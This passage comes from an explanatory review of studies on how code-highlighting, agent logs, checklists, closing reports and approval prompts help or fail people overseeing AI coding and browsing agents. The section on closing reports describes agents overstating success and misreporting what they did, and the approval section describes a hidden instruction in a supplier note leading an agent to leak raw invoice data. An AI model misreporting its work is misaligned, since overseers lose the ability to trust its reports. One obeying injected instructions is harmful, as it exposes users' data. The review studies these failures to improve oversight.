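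For the second kind, nine programmers corrected the solutions, with six working on each. A token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed it, deleted it or turned it into a comment. The researchers highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited. They call this an edit model, but it is a tally and can't provide edit probabilities for code that the nine programmers hadn't seen.

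A display that highlights more text will cover more faults by chance, so the researchers chose cut-offs that kept the totals similar. Across the three tasks, the edit model highlighted 203 characters and generation probability highlighted 205, but the amounts differed within individual tasks. Most of the edit model's highlights were in Ugly Number, which needed the most repair. In Base 7 it marked a single character, while generation probability marked several correct words. Some of the edit model's advantage on the two tasks other than Ugly Number may come from highlighting less text.

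### Speed, tests and opinions

Thirty programmers at a large American technology company then corrected all three solutions, one with no highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted and one with the edit model's highlights. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and the kind of highlighting used in each. Participants had ten minutes per task and could run their code and a set of tests as often as they liked.

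| Measure | No highlights | Low generation probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Share who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit model's highlights than with low-probability highlights (p = 0.003). They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was less certain (p = 0.066). They added significantly fewer characters with the edit model than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance (p = 0.145), although programmers passed the most tests with the edit model and the fewest with low-probability highlights on all three tasks. Highlighting low-probability tokens did not clearly help on any of these measures compared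 with showing plain code.

The ten-minute limit makes the times hard to interpret. The averages in the table imply that people who finished took about 7.6 minutes without highlights and 7.5 with the edit model's highlights. Nearly all of the difference in average time therefore came from more people finishing with those highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that the edit model's lead over generation probability would have been larger without the limit. This seems likely, because more people hit the limit with generation probability.

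The time limit also affected the test results. Everyone who finished Base 7 or Most Common Word in time passed all the tests, so the accuracy figures partly measure speed. On Ugly Number, though, everyone who finished in time without highlights passed all the tests, compared with half of those who had highlights from the edit model and a third of those who had highlights based on generation probability. No more than 11 people did this task in any condition, so the difference may mean little, but it doesn't suggest that highlights made finished work more accurate.

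Experience with Python seems to have mattered more than highlighting. People with less than a year of experience passed 8% of tests on average, while those with more than five years passed 52%.

Participants rated the edit model's highlights as clearly more useful than the others, but still gave them only a neutral 3.9 on a seven-point scale. One complained that a highlight didn't show whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the whole line.

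### Did the colour itself change what people edited?

When programmers saw the edit model's highlights, they left 35% of the highlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 87% of the other tokens. This difference alone doesn't show that the highlights had any effect, because the edit model highlights tokens that programmers tend to change, and they might have changed the same ones without the highlights.

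The researchers therefore looked at what happened to exactly the same tokens when people saw no highlights.

| Tokens | Survived without highlights | Survived when highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the edit model | 54% | 35% |
| Chosen for low generation probability | 77% | 74% |

Each row compares the same tokens with and without highlighting. Because the researchers assigned the highlighting at random, the drop from 54% to 35% is a fair estimate of its effect. The choice of tokens also mattered, since even without highlights these tokens survived only 54% of the time, compared with 79% for the average token.

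Colouring low-probability tokens made almost no difference. Colour alone evidently isn't enough to make people edit code, and one participant saw so many of these highlights that they ignored them as noise. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance and report no significance test, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

The edit model's highlights apparently led people to edit the highlighted code more without editing the rest any less, though they may have read the rest less carefully. Tokens without a highlight survived 87% of the time in the edit-model condition. In the condition with no highlights, tokens survived 79% of the time overall, but that figure includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have marked. The reported averages imply that the other tokens survived about 87% of the time there too.

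### The highlighted zero

In Base 7, the edit model highlighted only the unwanted "0". Deleting that character makes the program pass every test, but the program still gives a wrong answer in one edge case that the tests don't cover. To fix this silent defect, the programmer has to add code for that case, and a highlight can't mark missing code.

On this task, three of the nine people with the edit model's highlights submitted a program with the defect, as did three of the ten with low-probability highlights and two of the eleven with no highlights. These groups are too small to show a difference.

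The three participants with the edit model who made this mistake took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 and 7.5 minutes for those who made it in the other two groups. This may be a sign of overreliance, if people deleted the zero, saw the tests pass and stopped looking. Or the highlight may only have helped them find the first fault sooner, and they then overlooked the second as others did. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave the question open. Several participants said they took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct, so the worry about overreliance is reasonable, though these times can't confirm it.

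The researchers suggest, but didn't test, marking the margin beside places where something may be missing. This would at least direct people to omissions.

### Building an edit model for new code

The experiment tested edit-based highlighting under the best possible conditions, because the edit model was based on people's corrections to the same code. But those corrections came from only six programmers. At least four of them changed each token that the model selected, while participants in the main experiment who saw no highlights changed these tokens only 46% of the time. Some tokens probably reached the four-programmer cut-off by chance, and the ten-minute limit may have kept participants from making every change.

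A company could cover new code by training a real predictor on its users' edits. Makers of completion tools already track such edits to measure how well their products do. But these records contain what programmers changed, which isn't the same as what was wrong. Programmers may rename variables for taste, which would teach the model to highlight names, and errors that nobody noticed would stay unmarked.

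People overlook many errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on generated assertions, which state what must be true at a given point in a program. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. Judging assertions differs from editing code, but if programmers missed errors at a similar rate when editing, an edit model would leave many errors unmarked. A programmer who trusted unmarked code would then be likely to miss the same errors.

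Gros and Devanbu's estimates for single lines avoid this problem because their labels came from repairs that passed the tests. But their probes did much worse on real projects that weren't in the training data, so highlights based on these probes might often mark the wrong lines.

The 2022 model also made mistakes that are unusually easy to recognise. A programmer will probably see at once that a highlighted "end" doesn't belong in a Python program. Current models rarely make such errors, and highlighting a subtler one will help only if the programmer can work out what is wrong.

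### What programmers said they wanted

After the tasks, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed their participants five other designs. One displayed a single score for the whole completion, which most people disliked because it didn't help them find the error. One person felt little difference between 80% and 90%, and another expected to throw away the entire completion if the score was low. Highlighting single tokens, by contrast, could cover the screen in colour. Some participants suggested marking lines or blocks of code that do one job.

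Almost everyone objected to exact probabilities, even when these appeared only if the user pointed at a highlight. They had no context for interpreting the numbers and didn't want to spend time on them. But several people liked highlights of different strengths, because these would show them where to start in a long piece of code.

Many participants also asked for an explanation of what caused the uncertainty, and some wanted a slider to control how much the tool highlighted. Participants were less keen on highlights that changed as they typed. A design that offered alternative tokens was also unpopular, because typing a small correction seemed faster than choosing one from a list. They would have been more interested in alternatives for a whole line or block.

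In *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) heard similar views when they showed mock-ups to 12 developers. One would use highlighted tokens to decide which logic to check closely. The same developer found a score for the whole solution unhelpful, because even code with a 20% score might need only five lines of changes and still save time. Developers also liked an indicator of how familiar the model was with the language or software library in a file. One developer warned that any such signal could lead people to accept code without thinking or to reject a good suggestion.

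The two studies agree, but people's opinions of a design don't show whether it leads to better code. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 programmers trusted an AI reviewer most when it attached explanations to highlighted code, but followed its recommendations most often when it gave only general comments.

Microsoft's design guidance page *Visual uncertainty highlighting* presents edit-based highlights as a way to set users' expectations, and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire. This happened in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), which studied answers to medical questions rather than code. Colouring uncertain words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% but did not make them more accurate.

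### Highlights with alternatives and explanations

HiLDe, a later coding tool, does much of what these programmers asked for. It highlights a few important choices in generated code and lets the user pick a different option (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025).

In HiLDe, the strength of a highlight depends on both the model's uncertainty about a token and the importance of the choice. Its developers did not use uncertainty alone because the model is often uncertain about trivial matters such as variable names, and often certain about a popular but unsafe way of doing something. At each token, HiLDe takes several likely alternatives and has the model complete the line for each. A second model explains how each alternative differs from the original and rates the importance of the difference from 0 to 1.

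In one example, the generated code protects passwords with SHA-256, a function that turns each password into a scrambled string. SHA-256 is fast, so an attacker who steals the strings can try many guesses. HiLDe highlights the function's name and lists alternatives, including scrypt. It includes a note that scrypt resists this kind of attack because it needs a lot of memory. If the user picks scrypt, the model rewrites the code that follows.

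Eighteen programmers each did two short tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary completion tool. Both tools used the same model to write code, but the ordinary one had no highlights and offered up to five complete versions. The researchers didn't tell participants to concentrate on security.

Participants' code had 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe than with the other tool (an average of 2.7 compared with 3.9). They considered a suggestion for 76 seconds before accepting it, compared with 36 seconds with the other tool. They made 71% of their 42 deliberate security repairs with HiLDe. Tasks took about two minutes longer with HiLDe, a difference just short of statistical significance, and participants reported about the same mental effort with both tools.

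These results fit the earlier finding that generation probability needs some correction before it is useful for highlighting. They don't show how much the highlights contributed, because HiLDe always combined them with alternatives and explanations. The developers had also tuned HiLDe's instructions slightly towards security, which is what the study measured. An ordinary tool with a few security warnings might have achieved part of the improvement.

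HiLDe's alternatives were popular despite what the earlier interviews suggested, perhaps because the two designs differ. Someone who knows the right token can easily replace a wrong one, but participants in the HiLDe study rated their knowledge of software security at only 2.1 out of 5, and many of them wouldn't have thought of scrypt. HiLDe also showed how the whole line would change.

HiLDe didn't help with everything. One task was to write code that opens a file only if it is inside a certain folder. Participants often chose an alternative that blocked the simplest way around the check, but nobody using HiLDe picked the function that also handles links to files elsewhere. As with the highlighted zero, improving one part of the code may have made all of it look finished.

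### Doubts that no single token contains

A highlight suggests that code is wrong, but every token in a database query can be right for one reading of the request and the result can still mislead. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a request for the average rental price per day of a set of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. The average of the two daily prices, $3 and $1, is $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $6/4, or $1.50. All four models in the study computed the first figure, and the output from only two mentioned that there was a choice.

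The researchers built 204 sets of three requests that differed only in one such choice. One request left the choice open, and the other two each specified a different reading. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. The prompt asked for alternatives, but even on sets where a model could compute both readings, it returned both for the open request only 15% to 58% of the time. When a model left out a reading, it could usually compute that reading if asked for it directly.

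Highlighting the word for "average" in the query would hardly solve this, because it wouldn't show the user the alternative, and many people who ask for figures this way don't read the query. Xu and colleagues instead have a model first decide whether a request leaves a choice open, and then compute an answer for each reading separately. Compared with giving a single answer, this raised the share of open requests that got every reading by 29 to 63 percentage points. In tests with simulated users, it also needed fewer messages from the user than asking a clarifying question did. It remains unclear whether a real analyst shown $2.00 and $1.50 would choose the right one.

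In *PleaSQLarify*, Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026) had 12 people who knew some SQL test software that displays alternative readings of a request. The software generates many possible queries, groups those with similar results and shows the groups on a map. Users then answer yes-or-no questions about the features that best divide the remaining queries, such as whether to include a certain column.

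Four participants said they hadn't noticed that a request was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. One of them realised only then that films "lasting two hours" could mean exactly two hours or at least two hours. Five found a query they preferred to the one they had originally wanted. These results are encouraging, but the study didn't include an ordinary interface for comparison, so it can't show that the display led to better choices. Seven of the 12 participants had trouble at least once because they couldn't find their own reading among the candidates. Users can choose only from the readings the model has generated, and some participants wanted columns that few or none of the queries included.

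## Showing an agent's assumptions, steps and report of its work

A developer who leaves an agent working for an hour may come back to dozens of commands and hundreds of changed lines. Highlighting doubtful tokens is of limited use at that scale, and many of the agent's important choices, such as which folder to search, may not appear in the finished code. Makers of agents therefore use other displays for longer work. The table shows what five of these displays might contain for the request to delete old log files.

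| Display | Example | When the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | List the log folder, find files unchanged for thirty days, delete them | Before the work |
| Log of steps | Every command with its output | During and after the work |
| Requirements and assumptions | Required: delete only log files. Assumed: "old" means older than thirty days | Usually after the work |
| Closing report | "I deleted 212 old log files" | After the work |
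| Confidence rating | Green, yellow or red | Usually before the work |

Only the rating gives a direct estimate of how likely the agent is to succeed. Users have to form their own estimate from the other displays, and some make this easier than others. For example, the plan and the list of assumptions both include the thirty-day figure, but it is easy to miss in the plan because it is part of an ordinary step.

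### A traffic-light rating in a commercial agent

Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, rates its own chances of success. According to Devin's release notes (2025), the ratings first appeared in April 2025, in the agent's comments on items in a team's list of planned work. In May, Cognition added them to the agent's working sessions and remarked that coding agents can be overconfident. Devin shows a green, yellow or red mark at the start of a session, after making a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code.

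The rating also determines whether the agent carries out its plan automatically (green) or waits for the user's approval (yellow or red). According to Devin's documentation, green means that the agent can do the task alone, yellow means that it has specific questions, and red means that the task is best given to a human engineer. These meanings roughly correspond to acting, asking and stopping. Answering the agent's questions often turns a yellow rating green.

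Cognition says the ratings are "highly correlated with success" in its data, but the release notes give no figures. A strong correlation would mean that the colours rank tasks well, but it wouldn't show how often green tasks fail. The published definitions also don't mention how much harm a mistake could do, so a correction to a help page and a change to a payment system could presumably both be rated green.

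This matters because a green rating removes a chance to review the plan. A user who waits for the plan can notice that the agent is about to change the wrong part of the program, and Devin's *Interactive Planning* gives this as one reason to review plans. A team can also set up its task list so that a green label starts the coding without anyone reading the plan. If the ratings are overconfident, as the percentages from other agents were, some of the tasks that most need review could go ahead without it.

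Cognition has published no evidence on whether people edit or reject plans differently when they see yellow instead of green.

### Errors that users missed with a full log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, Microsoft Research's interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Magentic-UI shows the agent's plan, a text entry for every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser, and allow or refuse irreversible actions.

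In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at the same time. They all knew how agents work but hadn't used Magentic-UI before.

| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

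About half of the attempts therefore ended with a wrong result, although the user could have read everything the agent did. These figures measure the agent and the user together, so they don't show how often users noticed errors. Some users noticed a problem but failed to solve it, or didn't think it worth solving.

The aquarium task shows how users can miss an agent's small assumptions or fail to correct them. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three users noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two users noticed, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

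The log can be wrong as well. In the failed pizza order, the user had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The user believed this, but the cart contained only two.

Participants described the log as long, repetitive, and hard to pick up again after doing something else. Several read only the final result, or looked further only if it seemed odd. One saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway. A user who notices a warning sign may still not want to make the effort to check it.

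Users also changed their minds about what counted as success. Some added dishes to the order once they had seen the menu. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. An agent's initial estimate of success can therefore refer to a goal that the user later drops.

### A flowchart, a cited summary and a specification

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter accounts of an agent's work. The flowchart had a box for each important action and arrows to show their order. The citation design was a short written justification with underlined phrases that users could click to open the matching screenshots. The specification listed requirements, each ticked if the agent had met it, and assumptions, but left out most of the process. For a question about a train on Friday, one requirement would be that the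 agent had searched for trains on Friday. For a question about the price of a museum membership, one assumption might be that the user wouldn't bring guests.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. The questions required research on several web pages, so the agent only returned answers and changed nothing. Participants could also reply that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some questions. The full log was always available. The counts in the table follow from the reported percentages.

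| Design | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the specification, but each design had its own three questions, and the specification's may have been easier. People also spent about a third longer with the specification and went back to the full log more often (eight times, versus four for the flowchart and two for the citation design), so part of its advantage may come from the extra reading.

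When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the plan's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." Others were satisfied because the display included evidence for every criterion they could think of, and didn't notice that the evidence didn't support the answer.

The process did help some people. One participant, whose question depended on reviews by parents, saw that the agent had no step for checking whether a reviewer had children. A flowchart can reveal a missing step, but a step done badly looks the same in it as one done well.

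People disagreed about which display they liked, but on average they ranked the specification first and the full Magentic-UI interface last. When the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full interface came first, because of its detail, and the flowchart came last. Several found the specification hard to follow because it was so detached from what the agent had done.

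### A checklist linked to the log

The third study used a new interface designed to keep the specification's advantages without that drawback. The interface placed the requirements and assumptions below the agent's answer and linked each one to the relevant log entries and to highlighted parts of the screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

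The researchers wrote these lists by hand, basing them on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had mistakenly reported meeting it.

Twelve new participants each judged eight answers that the agent had produced with GPT-5. Each participant saw four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could search the web, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

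| Measure | Log | New interface | $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when they found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they found the error | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
| Confidence when they missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

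Like the effect sizes in the driving experiments, Hedges' $g$ is measured in standard deviations. It includes a small correction, because few data points tend to exaggerate the difference between two averages:

$$g = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{log}}}{s}\left(1 - \frac{3}{4\nu - 1}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation within the two groups and $\nu$ is the total number of judgments minus two. People who found an error took 41 seconds less with the new interface, and their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives −0.67, and the correction changes this to −0.65. The value for accuracy comes from a paired version of the measure, because every participant used both interfaces. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

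The intervals are wide. The one for speed runs from a saving of about a minute and a half to a slight delay. The one for confidence in missed errors only just excludes zero, and the calculation treats the judgments as independent even though the same 12 people made all of them. This probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

The reported averages imply that participants found the same number of errors, 13 of 24, with the log and with the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that they wrongly rejected when they had only the log.

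The change in confidence is more worrying. With the log, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.6) than when they accepted a right one (5.0), so their doubt was a useful signal. With the new interface, the two figures were nearly equal (4.8 and 4.7), so users no longer had that signal to look again or ask a colleague. This comparison is based on only 11 missed errors in each condition, and a larger study might find a smaller change.

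Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks caused this. The ticks showed only the agent's own judgment that it had met a requirement, though they looked like the results of an inspection. One participant said the interface seemed completely confident about every requirement it ticked. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the new interface also added assumptions, links and highlights.

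The researchers also note that many participants used the browser to answer the question themselves, which may have reduced the differences in the results. People with less time or less at stake would probably rely more on the display. If the agent had changed something, such as a booking or a set of files, repeating the work to check it would have been less practical.

### When every visible check passes

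Passing tests can reassure a programmer much as green ticks do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the quality of the agent's code, which was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, the code had a silent defect, so it broke one of the requirements but passed the available checks. In the remaining two, it visibly failed the checks, and a comment described the problem.

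Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to make the checks pass before handing in their work. According to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functionality, so passing them didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). There is no comparable rate for the visible failures, and one would mean little, because participants couldn't move on until the checks passed. According to the study, they identified these failures readily.

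Participants' confidence barely differed between defects they fixed and defects they missed. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed defect. In the first round of tasks, the average rating was 4.3 for fixed defects and 4.1 for missed ones, and in the second it was 4.2 and 3.9. The researchers analysed confidence in detail only for silent defects, so their results can't show whether people felt surer about correct code.

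Most participants did check the code in some way. The table shows where their efforts ended.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Saw output that revealed the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
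| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to add up a gym member's charges. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the fault, and neither would a careful test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. General checks were by far the most common point of failure, which suggests that people needed help deciding what to test more than encouragement to test.

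The defects differed greatly in difficulty. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect (average confidence 4.5), but only one of 12 fixed a program that merged back-to-back gym classes into one (average confidence 4.1). The overall fix rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Skill in Python also mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

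Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. Repairing a defect also takes time, so this difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough to fix the remaining defects.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done on a broader set of tests. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. About as many people did extra checking as before, but they more often recognised the defect when they saw evidence of it. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed, so the feedback seems to have improved their checking without making them better judges of their own work.

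A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the effect is real, an agent's occasional obvious mistakes would do little to keep its user alert, because most of its work in between would look fine.

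### Closing reports compared with the record

Many users read only the agent's final report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked how well such reports match what the agents did, using real sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of logs from public software projects.

They first looked for cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. For 339 such claims, they compared what the agent had reported with the commands, outputs and files in the record. Some claims belong to more than one group.

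| Kind of problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13% | It reported 14 pending tasks when its own listing showed 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12% | It presented a possible cause of silent audio as an established fact |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8% | It reported that a new fix was running well, but the health check had tested the old version |

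These shares describe errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so errors that are hard to notice are probably underrepresented.

To find out how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from a separate random sample, each from a different session. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. A missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful, and they left a claim undecided if the record couldn't settle it.

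The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37%). Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. They also tested an automatic detector on 2,356 of the claims, and its reported scores imply that about one in five of these was unfaithful.

An unfaithful claim doesn't necessarily mean the code was bad, since a report can give a wrong count even when the work is good. The developers in SWE-chat chose to log their sessions, so the rate may be different in companies. Even for these reports, the 37% figure may be too low, because the researchers counted a report with only undecided claims as having no unfaithful ones.

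The agents had usually done some real work. The agent in the first example had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before reporting "Done". Another agent tried to fix a plugin that made a coding program hang. In a test with a stand-in for the real program, the plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the program should now start normally. The program hung again when the user tried it. The test result was genuine, but it didn't show that the real program would start.

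When users challenged such a claim, sorting out the problem took a median of three further messages from the user and nearly six minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These figures include repairing the work itself, so better reporting would save only part of this effort.

Software can catch many of these claims before the user reads them. The detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, receives the report, the record and instructions based on the kinds of problem in the table. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were right. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were right. A reviewer who can look up the disputed part of the record can probably tolerate false alarms at these rates. Yang and colleagues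 didn't test whether people who saw the flags made better decisions.

### Assumptions the user can test

Yang and colleagues suggest a more accurate report for the plugin, stating that it started with the stand-in and that starting the real program still needed to be checked. Unlike the agent's assurance, this report would show the user what to try next. Likewise, a user who reads "I assumed that the family lives outside Washington State" can confirm or correct the assumption at once.

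A description of sensible steps gives the user much less information for judging the result. Someone who reads that an agent visited the aquarium's site, looked up the prices and compared the totals will probably see nothing wrong, even if one of the prices was a guess.

The evidence for the second point is stronger. In the design study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants said they accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable. Accepting answers for this reason is risky because, in the mismatches Yang and colleagues found, real edits and passing tests often accompanied claims that those edits and tests didn't support.

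Support for listing assumptions comes mainly from the same design study. Six of its 12 participants praised the lists, and two used them to find errors. One participant liked the specification because it also showed what the agent had looked for and failed to find, whereas the other designs gave an unjustified impression of confidence. But the researchers never tested assumptions separately from ticked requirements. In their final study, people who saw both found no more errors than with the log.

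A warning also has to be specific to be useful. Everyone in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they still missed most of the silent defects. A warning such as "No test includes a refund" would probably have helped more, because it points to an example that reveals the fault. The researchers propose that future tools highlight untested requirements this way, but they haven't tried it.

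None of the three papers varied a stated probability of success. They can't show whether a user who reads "60% likely to be correct" beside a report would check it more carefully than one who reads "95%", or whether either number would help a user who already has a good list of assumptions.

Such a list is also harder to produce than it looks in these studies. People wrote the lists for Magentic-UI by hand, with the whole record in front of them. An agent can list only the assumptions it recognises, and the database models that silently chose one meaning of "average" suggest that it will overlook some. Two participants in the final study saw few or no assumptions and suspected that the list was incomplete. Others might take a short list as a sign that there was little to check.

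Three participants wanted to change the requirements or assumptions and have the agent redo the work to match. A user could then replace "older than thirty days" with "older than the last release" without writing a new request. But for a deletion, the agent would have to show its assumptions before acting.

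## Asking users to approve each action

An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one specific action before it runs. An agent about to delete something can use the prompt to show its assumptions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. One request, such as reorganising a program's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts. Most prompts show the command and very little about what it will do.

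### What a prompt leaves out

For the request to delete old log files, a prompt might contain two buttons and this command:

`find /srv/app/logs -type f -mtime +30 -delete`

A user who knows the notation can see the folder and the thirty-day cutoff. The prompt doesn't show how many files match, whether a backup exists, or that the agent guessed what "old" means. It also gives no estimate of how likely the command is to be wrong.

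A short command can give the user little idea of what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to the incidents in 31 of the 290 reports they analysed. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session.

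For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about permission requests. Many respondents look at only part of a request, with 32% checking which file it names and 25% focusing on the command or title. They also care about consequences that prompts rarely show. For example, 69% are less willing to allow a deletion, and one interviewee relied on backups to make deletions recoverable. The researchers suggest that prompts should show whether and how the user can undo an action.

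### Prompts that show the consequence

Better approval prompts do seem to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four prompt designs on misleading requests. In one, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals, but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

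Eighty volunteers each saw one design and made 12 decisions. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Wrong actions approved | Right actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
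| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

People learned from the statement of the consequence that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of rearranging it is less certain. After adjustment, the last design reduced wrong approvals by 8 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranged from a reduction of 20 points to an increase of 4.

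People's confidence hardly distinguished their good decisions from their bad ones. The Brier score for their confidence (lower is better) fell from 0.21 with the short description to 0.14 with the last design, mostly because people made more accurate decisions with the last design. Someone who always stated their group's accuracy as their confidence would have scored almost as well, with 0.22 and 0.16.

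None of the four designs showed a probability of error. Wrong actions were also far more common than in ordinary work, which probably kept people alert.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which few of the proposed actions were wrong. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

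Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of this drop may be because testers who click quickly also get through more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts by default with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs, and people may look more carefully at requests that affect their own projects. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual.

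The prompts also contained no information about uncertainty, so the study measures how well people notice danger unaided. It doesn't show how they would respond to a prompt that marked one command as doubtful.

### What approval rates mean

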